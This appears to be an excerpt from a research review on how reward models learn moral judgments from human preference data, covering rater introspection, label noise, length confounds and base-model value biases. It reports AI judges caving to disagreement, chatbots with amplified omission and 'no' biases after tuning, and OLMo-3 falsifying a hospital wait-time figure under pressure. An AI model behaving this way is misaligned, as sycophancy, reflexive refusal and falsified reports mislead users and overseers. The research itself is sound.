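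The AI judges gave in much more often when the experimenter disagreed with them. In another condition, the experimenter stated the model's choice correctly, then said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%.

Wu's last experiment tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu reversed a random share of the choices in the same dataset's 160,800 training pairs and trained two small reward models on the result. The average score difference between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed in the smaller model and about 33% in the larger one. Accuracy fell less sharply. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model was only 0.9 percentage points worse at predicting choices it had not seen, and with 30% it was 4.5 points worse.

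The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain this. If 80% of raters prefer answer A, the fitted score difference is log(80/20), or about 1.39. Reversing 20% of all labels at random means A wins in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the records, which shrinks the difference by nearly half, to log(68/32), or about 0.75. A still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which answer does.

Wu also checked whether the damaged reward models could still pick good answers. Another language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each damaged model selected the answers it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels graded the selections. The more labels Wu had reversed, the smaller the advantage over picking at random, and with half of them reversed there was none. That last result was inevitable, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. Even the useless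 reward model gave its top answers higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, which Wu describes as an illusion of optimization. Any scoring rule would do the same, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four. Still, developers can't rely on steady accuracy or rising scores as evidence that their labels are good.

It also mattered which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. If writing reasons changes any choices, it presumably changes close calls first, so even a modest effect could considerably weaken the signal. But Wu reversed these labels deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking for reasons would reverse any. Testing that requires experiments in which people think about their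 reasons before they choose.

### When the request changes the choice

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students evaluate strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Students who first analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who only gave their opinion. In a teaching video based on the experiment, Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel give an average correlation with the experts' ratings of nearly 0.6 for the students who gave no reasons and below 0.2 for those who did.

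A second study followed 243 students who were choosing college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, and others had to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than those of students who did neither. Rating all the attributes seems to have worsened students' choices by moderating their judgments, so that the courses looked more alike. This is relevant to preference data because some projects, such as *HelpSteer2-Preference*, have raters grade each answer on several qualities before comparing the two.

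Expert opinion is a questionable standard for jam, though, because a student who prefers a brand the experts dislike hasn't clearly made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raise this objection to the earlier work themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, and use the students' own later satisfaction as the standard instead.

Researchers showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, including a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters. Afterward, they were unexpectedly offered one to take home, and they chose it while the experimenter was out of the room.

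Twenty of the 21 students who had not analyzed their reasons took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About three weeks later, a researcher phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up, and would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. The students who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied on the combined measure, even though on the day itself they had rated the posters they chose as highly as the others had rated theirs.

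Wilson and colleagues propose that people give weight to whatever is easy to put into words. It is easier to say something nice about a cat on a rope than to say what is appealing about water lilies. On average, the students listed 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. For the paintings, the averages were much closer, at 1.59 and 1.20. On this account, the students then adopted the opinion their list implied and chose a poster based on it. Once it was on the wall, they stopped analyzing it and went back to their usual way of looking at pictures, and some who had chosen a humorous poster regretted it.

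The change in choices fits this account well. The evidence is weaker for the last step, in which the old preference returns. The study didn't measure what the students thought of the posters before they wrote anything, and only six of those who had analyzed their reasons and taken a humorous poster answered the follow-up call. The study doesn't seem to have a published direct replication either, so there is little reason to trust the size of its effects.

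Wilson and colleagues also describe limits to the effect. It was strongest among students who had taken few art courses, possibly because people who know a subject have more consistent beliefs about it, so they can cite any of those beliefs as reasons without misleading themselves. It should not arise for something like a can opener, whose easily named features are also the ones that matter. Paying attention to a feeling without trying to explain it did not disrupt attitudes in earlier studies. Some feelings also deserve to be disrupted, and the researchers give racial prejudice as an example of a reaction that people might do well to examine.

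A rater comparing two chatbot answers can easily name features such as length, formatting and the number of facts, but condescension or a subtle willingness to help a user deceive somebody is harder to describe. If the same mechanism applies here, asking raters for reasons before they choose would push their choices toward the easily named features. But posters and jam are matters of taste, and moral judgments may respond differently.

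### When having to justify a judgment improves it

Psychologists have found that expecting to explain their judgments can make people think better. In their review of this research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly when people learn about it before forming an opinion, when the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy, and when people don't know the audience's views. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move toward its view, and those who have already committed themselves defend the position they took.

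An experiment that Tetlock published in 1983 shows that it matters when people learn they will have to give reasons. Participants read the evidence in a murder case, and those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. This bias disappeared when participants were told before reading that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them afterward did not help, presumably because they had already interpreted the later evidence in light of the earlier.

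There is some evidence that reflection changes moral judgments in particular. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, gave people dilemmas about harming one person for a greater good, along with a short test of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. The test was meant to put people in a reflective frame of mind. Higher scores went with greater acceptance of the harmful act among people who took the test first (a correlation of 0.39), but not among those who judged the dilemmas first. A later project, *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, failed to replicate this result, finding a correlation of 0.14 that was not statistically significant.

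In their second experiment, Paxton and colleagues used the story of the siblings Julie and Mark, which had left some people unable to justify their disapproval. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the couple had done nothing wrong. The strong argument softened people's judgments more than the weak one did, but only when the researchers made them think for a while before answering. So people can respond to the quality of a moral argument if they have time to think. However, these participants were responding to an argument they had been given, not searching for reasons of their own.

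Three experiments described in PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* more closely match what a rater does. Some participants had to think about their reasons before answering moral dilemmas, and others had to rely on their intuitions. In all three experiments, thinking about reasons made people more likely to oppose actions that cause harm and to support actions that prevent it. Asking people to think about their *intuitions* had no such effect, so extra attention alone doesn't explain the result. Thinking about reasons affected how people weighed costs and benefits in only one of the experiments.

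Asking for reasons can therefore change moral choices as well as choices about posters. It is harder to establish whether the changed choices are better. Tetlock could show an improvement because the order of the evidence should not affect a verdict, but most moral comparisons have no such test. They also have no equivalent of the follow-up in the poster study, in which researchers phoned participants three weeks later to ask whether the poster was still on the wall.

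### Before or after the click

The most important decision in designing a rating task is whether to ask for reasons before or after the choice is final. Raters who are asked beforehand may favor the choice that is easier to explain, but they may also think more carefully because they have to justify it. Asking afterward, when raters can no longer change their answer, protects that particular choice, though the swap experiments show that the reason they give may still describe it badly.

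In practice the separation is less clean, because raters judge many pairs. After the first request for a reason, they know that more are coming and may start to choose answers they can defend. Explaining one choice can also affect later ones. A rater who praises an answer for its thoroughness may well look for thoroughness in the next pair. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note earlier findings that people come to like an option swapped in for the one they chose more within seconds of receiving it. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that when people mistakenly thought they had picked the wrong face, they rejected the one they wanted, and their later preferences changed to match.

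Raters may decide before they click. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of two AI answers so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Raters reread something in 54% of trials, and in about three quarters of those trials, the last thing they reread was the answer they then chose. The researchers interpret this as a final check before submitting. If they are right, some raters have already settled on an answer and are looking for support before anyone asks them for a reason. But raters may instead reread an answer because they are starting to prefer it.

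Some rating tasks give raters reasons instead of asking for them, which is even riskier. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of the plausibility of answers to everyday questions, and showed raters arguments written by an AI model. An argument against a correct answer lowered its average rating by more than a point on a five-point scale. A developer who shows raters an AI-written critique before they choose may therefore collect judgments that reflect the model's opinion rather than the raters' own.

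Who reads the reasons also matters. Lerner and Tetlock would expect raters to think hardest when they have to satisfy a careful reader whose opinion they don't know. But many raters write for the company that pays them, often with its guidelines at hand. OpenAI's early project also tended to reject applicants who disagreed with its researchers too often. Under those conditions, having to give reasons may mostly teach raters to agree with the reviewer.

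Most participants in the experiments by Cushman and colleagues could explain why they judged harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, but not why they judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. If people give weight to what they can say, as Wilson and colleagues describe, asking for reasons before the choice should weaken the distinction between means and side effects but leave the one between actions and omissions intact. None of the experiments described here tested this prediction, and the finding that reasons make people more sensitive to moral norms suggests that the results might not match it exactly.

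## How could a reward model learn a moral distinction that no rater stated?

A reward model can learn a distinction that raters couldn't explain or didn't even notice. If answers differ in some way that the model can detect, and raters regularly choose one kind over the other, training makes that difference affect the score.

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers. Its final layer multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results. As a simplification, suppose that each number measures one feature of the answer, such as how formal it is or whether it contains an apology. After each comparison, training changes the weight on a feature as follows:

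change in weight = step size × (1 − P) × (feature in chosen answer − feature in rejected answer)

Here P is the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice under the Bradley–Terry formula. If both answers have the feature to the same degree, the weight does not change. If the feature is as common in rejected answers as in chosen ones, the changes roughly cancel out over many comparisons. If it is more common in chosen answers, the weight grows until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices. The formula does not include the raters' reasons. In practice, training also adjusts the layers that compute the features, so the features can change to fit the choices too.

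*SparseRM* (2025) makes this selection explicit. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal state into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. The method counts how often each component is active in preferred and in rejected answers, then builds a reward model from the components with the largest differences. It needs the raters' choices but no description of what any component means.

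Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders to identify the features that raters' choices depend on, without specifying them in advance. Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of the preference signal. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reported five to ten such features per dataset, including "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". So choices reveal features that nobody asked raters to name. But if a few broad features carry most of the signal, a reward model has to learn a rare moral distinction from the rest.

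### An invented example

Suppose users ask for an example of a hard decision a good doctor could defend. One answer defends a doctor who sends the only supply of a drug to a ward of five patients, knowing that a sixth patient elsewhere will die without it. The other defends a doctor who withholds the drug from one patient to learn from the death how to save five others. In both answers five people live and one dies, and the two match in length, tone and detail. They differ only in whether the death is a side effect of saving the five or the means of saving them. Thousands of other pairs repeat this contrast in different settings, and raters prefer the side-effect answer 73% of the time.

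The weight on this feature starts at zero, so the reward model at first gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. In every 100 comparisons, raters choose the side-effect answer 73 times, which pushes the weight up, and the other answer 27 times, which pushes it down. As the weight rises, the model gives the side-effect answer a higher chance, so each upward push gets smaller and each downward push gets larger. When the score difference reaches about 1.0, the model gives the side-effect answer a 73% chance. The upward pushes then total 73 × 0.27 = 19.7 and the downward pushes total 27 × 0.73 = 19.7, so the weight stops moving.

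Suppose the raters also write rationales, and all of them object that the rejected answer "defends letting a patient die", which is true of both answers. A model that could use only the features named in the rationales would give both answers the same score and predict at chance. The model trained on choices would be right 73% of the time, the highest accuracy possible when raters split 73 to 27 and nothing else distinguishes the pairs.

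Real rationales would probably do a little better than this, since about a third of the explanations that Cushman and colleagues collected for this kind of judgment were adequate. A model trained on rationales would also normally have the answers. The example shows only that choices can contain a distinction that the accompanying reasons leave out.

### What has to hold outside the example

The example works because the pairs vary in the relevant feature, raters tend to judge it the same way, the underlying language model can represent it, and no easier feature correlates with it. Ordinary preference data may fail to meet any of these conditions.

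A reward model needs enough pairs that differ on a distinction to learn it, and a weaker preference takes more pairs to detect. With a 73% preference, about 20 relevant pairs are enough to put the result two standard errors away from an even split. With a 53% preference, it takes about 1,100. Those figures assume that somebody already knows which feature to check, whereas a reward model has to pick it out from thousands of others. Movva and colleagues distinguish between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its raters express. If hardly any pairs contrast a harmful means with a harmful side effect, the dataset can't measure this preference, however strongly raters feel about it.

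Raters also have to agree to some extent. If half of them prefer side-effect answers 73% of the time and the other half prefer the opposite just as often, the overall split is even and the fitted difference is zero, even though each rater has a consistent tendency.

Language models train on plenty of text about intentions, excuses and collateral damage, so they plausibly encode something close to the difference between means and side effects. If a model has no usable version of a feature, training on raters' choices may create one, but that would take far more examples, and the model might just memorize particular pairs.

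Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state similar conditions formally. They require that the extracted features include everything that affects raters' choices, and that every combination of features has some chance of occurring. They also require that people who judge one kind of text do not differ systematically from people who judge another. This condition fails if, for example, medical experts ask more technical questions than other users and are also more inclined to like technical answers.

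They tested a version of this problem on the dataset by Bai and colleagues, in which raters judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harm in conversations meant to provoke bad behavior. They added artificial labels to a copy of the data for the missing combinations, such as harm in an ordinary request, and trained three designs of reward model that took the standard to apply as an input. When the training data paired each standard only with its usual kind of prompt, all three designs fell to just below 55% accuracy on the swapped combinations. A moral distinction that raters express only while trying to provoke a model may therefore have little effect on scores in everyday conversations.

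### When the better answer is also longer

The remaining condition, that no easier feature correlates with the moral one, is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose the side-effect answer in the invented example is always longer, perhaps because explaining that nobody wanted the patient to die takes more words. The score difference of 1.0 can then come from the moral feature, from length, or from any mixture of the two. The table compares three reward models that fit the training data equally well.

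| Weight on side effect over means | Weight on being longer | Predicted share choosing the side-effect answer in training pairs | Same prediction when the side-effect answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 73% | 27% |

More data of the same kind would never separate the three, but they would affect a language model very differently, because the last one rewards it simply for writing more.

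A few exceptions help only a little. If the side-effect answer is longer in 90% of the pairs, a reward model that uses only length still predicts 68.4% of the choices (0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27), against 73% for one that uses the moral feature. A developer could easily attribute a gap of less than five points to noise. On new pairs in which length is unrelated to the moral feature, the length-only model's accuracy drops to 50%.

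Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found the same pattern in an experiment with two features of real AI answers, truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated the choices from a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters, then varied the correlation between the two features in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar new pairs fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs with the opposite correlation fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Testing a reward model on held-out pairs from its own dataset would have missed most of this drop. The correlation in the full dataset they drew on is 0.63, well within this range.

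Length also has the advantage that a model can measure it exactly. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which preferences depended only on an answer's content. The fitted model had a noisy measure of content and an exact measure of length, and the two were correlated. It gave length a weight of about 0.53, though the true weight was zero. A language model probably represents a subtle moral feature relatively noisily, so a reward model may assign some of that feature's weight to length, formatting or tone, even when the data contain enough exceptions to tell them apart.

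This problem also arises in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among those raters choose, and that tuning greatly amplifies even a slight skew. Balancing the training data for length reduces the reliance on length, but lowers overall accuracy and more than doubles the failure rate on prompts where raters do want the longer answer. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), however, prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that a learner can recover the features behind the intended preferences, even without a measure of the misleading ones, if text arises in the way they assume. The proof does not establish whether a rare moral feature in ordinary conversations meets those assumptions.

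### Delphi and the exceptions to rules

Delphi was an early large-scale attempt to teach a language model morality from people's judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million examples of judgments about everyday situations. The researchers assembled it from existing datasets and left the crowdworkers' judgments unchanged. Delphi answers moral questions, whereas a reward model scores pairs of answers, but both must generalize from many individual judgments without a theory of what those judgments have in common.

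This approach worked fairly well on ordinary tests. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) put the test performance of models trained on such datasets, including Delphi, at about 70% to 85%. But they expected these models to have trouble with completely new cases, because people are flexible about rules in ways that a broad collection of verdicts may not cover.

Jin and colleagues' own test set has 148 short stories about three rules that vary the details of each situation in small steps. Only 5% of people said that somebody whose flight leaves in three hours may skip to the front of the line, while 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting. The researchers also made up a rule against cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. When the purpose of the rule was to avoid distracting children in the art tent, 70% said that a child could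 break it to escape a bee. Because the rule was new to them, they can't have been recalling a verdict about it. They seem to have considered what the rule was for and who would be better or worse off.

A model could score well on familiar questions about waiting in line and property by learning which actions usually go with disapproval, and then fail when the purpose of a rule changes. A prompting method that took a language model through such considerations step by step did best on this test, beating seven existing models by 6.2 points on F1, a measure of accuracy that combines two types of error. Those models are several generations old, so the scores don't show what current models can do. Cases that differ in one morally relevant detail are still a better test than a random sample of everyday judgments.

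Delphi's developers presented it as a model of "descriptive ethics", meaning that it reports what people think is right instead of what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) questions how diverse its data were, and argues that a system that gives moral judgments inevitably creates and reinforces norms, even if its data are representative. The same applies to a reward model, perhaps more so, because developers use its predictions to change another model's behavior.

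### Who should get the kidney?

Researchers at Duke University, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere study how to learn moral judgments from people's choices about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants compare two hypothetical patients and choose which one should get the only available kidney. A short list of features describes each patient, such as how many years of life they would gain, how long they have waited, and how many dependents they have.

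Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to judge 60 such pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analyzed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another. Models fitted to each person's choices predicted those choices with an average accuracy of 91% in the first study and 89% in the second.

This is impressive, but the experiments were designed to meet most of the conditions for learning. The models receive the relevant features as numbers and don't have to discover them in text. The researchers also drew the features of most patients at random, so a patient with more dependents was no more likely to have waited longer. Preference data from chatbots don't supply the relevant features as numbers or vary them at random.

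The models still recovered something that participants could not fully state. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about their kidney allocation choices. Many said that weighing the features against each other best described what they did, but when asked further, they could say only which features mattered more, not how much more. A model fitted to their choices estimates how much more. The unstated part of the judgment is modest, since people could name the features, but it is evidence that choices contain information that people's explanations leave out.

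### How steady the choices are

A person's consistency limits how well any model can predict their answers. Boerstler and colleagues repeated six of the pairs in every session, changing the order of the patients and features so that people would be less likely to notice the repetition. In the larger study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the case, but only 86% to 88% of the time when people disagreed. Five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent.

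Inconsistent answers to the contested cases took longer on average than consistent ones, so haste is not a good explanation. People were least consistent when the model fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores. These choices are also the most informative about how a person weighs one feature against another.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, and models of different people about 74%. This comparison understates how much people agree with themselves, because the models of the same person were each fitted to only one session, while the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions.

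As a further check, Boerstler and colleagues invented a decision-maker who followed a fixed rule with perfect consistency, and fitted models to its choices in the same way. Those models agreed only about 88% of the time, so more than half of the apparent change in real people could come from fitting models to so few choices.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of study with 404 people over three to five sessions in *Moral Change or Noise?*. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Models trained on individuals had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models both shifted than for people whose answers and fitted models both stayed stable.

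Reward models normally pool everyone's choices, and the same study included a comparison that tested pooling. A small language model, GPT-2, trained on the combined data made more errors for every group of participants than models trained on each person separately. GPT-2 is very old and the methods differed in other ways, so the size of the gap means little. Even so, the figures of around 90% are for models of one person at a time, and a single model of many people shouldn't be expected to match them.

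### Right answers from the wrong rule

Participants' own accounts differ from the fitted models. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, some people considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One explained that a child losing a parent is enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. Others ignored small differences, gave each patient points, or looked at one feature only when patients tied on another. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One said that working hours after the transplant shouldn't count, then found that they did in a particular case because they seemed to indicate quality of life.

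In the larger study, people who had finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. According to the fitted models, those with the most stable answers relied on few features, but they reported using more. They may have listed considerations that sounded relevant, or they may have accurately reported features they used only to break ties, which would hardly show up in a fitted model. Their choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

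Researchers need to know the true rule to check a fitted model properly, so Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) simulated decision-makers in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. One simulated decision-maker gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents, and a point to any patient who had waited more than six years. It then added random noise and chose the patient with more points. An ordinary model, in which each extra year or dependent counts the same, predicted 74% of its choices. A model that could represent thresholds predicted 76% and recovered the cutoffs.

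The right rule and a wrong one differ by only two points of accuracy here, but they can give very different results for particular patients. If two patients differ only in that one has waited seven years and the other fifteen, the true rule ranks them equally, while the ordinary model clearly favors the second. The differences are even harder to see with real participants. In the smaller of the two datasets that Cousins and colleagues used, eleven of twelve modeling methods had an average accuracy between 85% and 90%, although they represent decisions in very different ways.

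High accuracy is thus good evidence that raters' choices follow some pattern, but weak evidence about which pattern the model has learned. To find out whether a reward model distinguishes harm as a means from harm as a side effect, researchers would have to test it on new pairs that differ only in this respect. The pairs would need to come from settings that the training data do not cover, and the side-effect answer would need to be shorter in half of them. If the model still scored the side-effect answers higher, it would have learned the distinction or something very close to it. It might not have learned this from raters, because a language model can pick up moral leanings from the text it trains on before it is trained on raters' choices.

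## Which moral patterns in a reward model come from its raters, and which from elsewhere?

Suppose a careful test shows that a reward model gives lower scores to answers that endorse using harm as a means. It may have learned this pattern from raters who chose such answers less often. The pattern could also come from the language model it started from, which had already been trained on novels, court rulings and arguments about the trolley problem. Or it could come from how the developer collected the choices, for example from a rating scale that raters misunderstood or a rule about whose choices to discard.

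A reward model starts as a language model with a new final layer, so at first the only features it can weigh are those the language model learned from text. If the language model closely links kindness and loyalty, training on choices that favor kind answers will also raise the scores of loyal ones, even if no rater judged loyalty. To find out where a pattern comes from, researchers have to change one possible source and keep the others fixed.

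### Love or freedom

Two reward models trained on identical preference data can still give their highest scores to different answers to the same question. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which reward models scored every entry in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

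To see how general this was, the researchers tested ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Scoring whole vocabularies on every version would have taken too much computing, so for the main comparison they scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists compiled. One dictionary lists words about agency (individual goals and achievement, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers about the best thing than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The differences reversed for the worst thing, as they should if the scores reflect values. The gaps were about 0.4 standard deviations.

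The other dictionary covers five "moral foundations", kinds of moral intuition in a theory that Haidt helped develop. The table shows which family of reward models ranked each kind of word higher.

| Words about | As the best thing | As the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

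Of the five moral foundations, only care reverses as agency and communion do. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher as both the best and the worst thing, so they may just score such words highly in general. The evidence for inherited differences is therefore much stronger for agency, communion and care than for the other four foundations.

Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the language models on which the reward models were built. Even before chat tuning, small versions of Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words, and small versions of Gemma to communion words. They also compared the chat versions of the two families in 21 pairings of different sizes. In every pairing, "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama and "Love" of Gemma, and the gap generally grew with model size.

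In the most informative experiment, researchers trained reward models from Llama and from Gemma on the same set of raters' choices, with the same settings and the Bradley–Terry loss, and saved copies along the way. With about 77,000 choices, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and never closed. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 choices, more than the 86,000 comparisons in Bai and colleagues' first batch.

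Training on 100,000 choices didn't always remove the differences between reward models built on different language models. The one built on Alibaba's Qwen favored communion more strongly than the Gemma one, and after 100,000 choices it still differed from both the Gemma and Llama ones. Another research group's reward models kept a large gap between Llama and Gemma even after training on more than 630,000 choices, possibly because the group used a method designed to preserve much of the original language model.

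These experiments show that a reward model's values can depend on its base model, the language model it started from, but not that the base model usually has more influence than the raters. Raters almost never compare "Love" with "Freedom" as one-word answers, so their choices did little to train the reward model to rank one above the other. Their choices presumably matter much more for something they judge thousands of times, such as insults. Rare moral distinctions are more like the choice between "Love" and "Freedom", so the base model can have more influence on how the reward model scores them. This makes it harder to capture raters' unstated intuitions about those distinctions.

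Patterns that all reward models share are harder to trace than differences between them. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared how seven reward models scored the possible answers to opinion survey questions with how 60 groups of Americans had answered them. Overall agreement with people varied mostly by model, but ranking the groups by how closely each model matched them gave fairly similar orders (average rank correlation 0.67). The closest matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education. The seven models had different base models and different training data, so the shared order could come from text common to the base models' pretraining or from habits common to many raters. It could also be partly statistical, since a group with evenly divided opinions will resemble any model whose scores are close together.

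### Moral judgments without any labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested how much everyday morality four base models contain before any tuning. They used 2,024 yes-or-no questions from the Commonsense Norm Bank, the collection of judgments used to train Delphi. A typical question is whether it is polite to quit a job with no notice.

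Their method searches for a coherent set of answers. It starts by giving a few items random labels of "true" or "false", then labels more items and revises earlier labels. At each step, it scores how well the base model can predict each label from all the others and subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as calling an act both polite and impolite. It usually keeps a change only if the combined score improves. The Norm Bank's creators had labeled every item, but the researchers use those labels only at the end, to count how many of the method's answers match.

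In all four models, at least 81% of the judgments matched the human labels. This was about as good as fine-tuning on those labels, and better than asking the chat versions of the same models. The smallest Llama base model had done only slightly better than chance when asked directly, so the method drew out judgments that direct questions did not. Results varied more on a second benchmark, *ETHICS*. On its commonsense morality items, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% in the smallest Llama model and from 67% to 96% in a Mistral model. On its utilitarian items, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, both models reached only 60%.

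If a base model can produce most of these judgments without labels, a reward model that also gets them right may have learned very few of them from its raters. Common moral opinions are therefore a poor test of what a reward model has learned from people's choices. However, both benchmarks had been public for years when companies gathered the text for these models, so that text may have included some of the items and their answers. The judgments also still come from people, but from those who wrote the text rather than the raters a developer paid.

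### Chatbots that would rather do nothing

Base models can't explain every moral pattern in a chatbot, because some patterns appear only after tuning. In the first study in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), 285 people representative of the US population and four chatbots (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) judged the same 22 cases. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on an employer. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, as when a drought requires everyone to save water.

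The chatbots were more altruistic than people in the cases about the common good. In the moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person who hates a job that helps many people. In cases like this, human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The chatbots also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none.

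A second study, with 474 people, found another bias, toward answering "no." In one example, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Anyone who answers "no" to "Do you leave the call to help?" should answer "yes" to "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" Most of the chatbots leaned toward "no" in both versions, so their advice depended on the wording. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. According to 404 Media, changing the wording moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the chatbots' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

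In the last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the version tuned for chat had both biases. Neither the untuned version nor Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments, had them. Since all three versions were first trained on the same text, the biases probably came from tuning for chat. Learning from human behavior in general doesn't seem to produce them, since Centaur had neither. However, the untuned model's answers may have been too noisy to reveal a preference for inaction.

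Maier told Dolan that aligning the model with what "the company and its users" considered good behavior had caused the biases. Developers usually train a chatbot to imitate example answers and to refuse dangerous requests, as well as to produce the answers that raters choose. Cheung and colleagues compared Llama before and after all this training, so their comparison doesn't establish which part was responsible. They also did not test a reward model, and some developers tune on rater choices without using one.

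Some evidence suggests that a model can acquire a moral pattern before it is trained on any choices between answers. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how often models act against their own moral judgment. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and three jobs, including Dana's, depend on reporting less than 30. OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, judged that Dana should record the true figure. When placed in Dana's position, it recorded 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios that passed the study's checks, it acted against its own judgment about one time in five.

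Ai2 publishes copies of its models from each stage of tuning, so Reblitz-Richardson could look for the stage at which this began. OLMo-3 already committed more such violations under pressure after it had learned to imitate example answers, and later training on preferences between answers did not enlarge the effect. This is a different failing from omission bias, in a fairly small model, but it shows why a pattern that comes from tuning doesn't necessarily come from raters.

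### Could raters cause a bias they do not have?

People in these studies had almost no bias toward answering "no" regardless of how a question was worded. A reward model therefore can't have copied such a bias from its raters' moral intuitions, unless raters are very unlike the participants. The raters' choices could still have created the bias. Many people ask chatbots about plans that are risky or unkind, and raters will sensibly choose the answers that advise against them, so the word "no" is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. A model could then learn to favor the word itself, just as it can learn to favor length when the better answers are longer.

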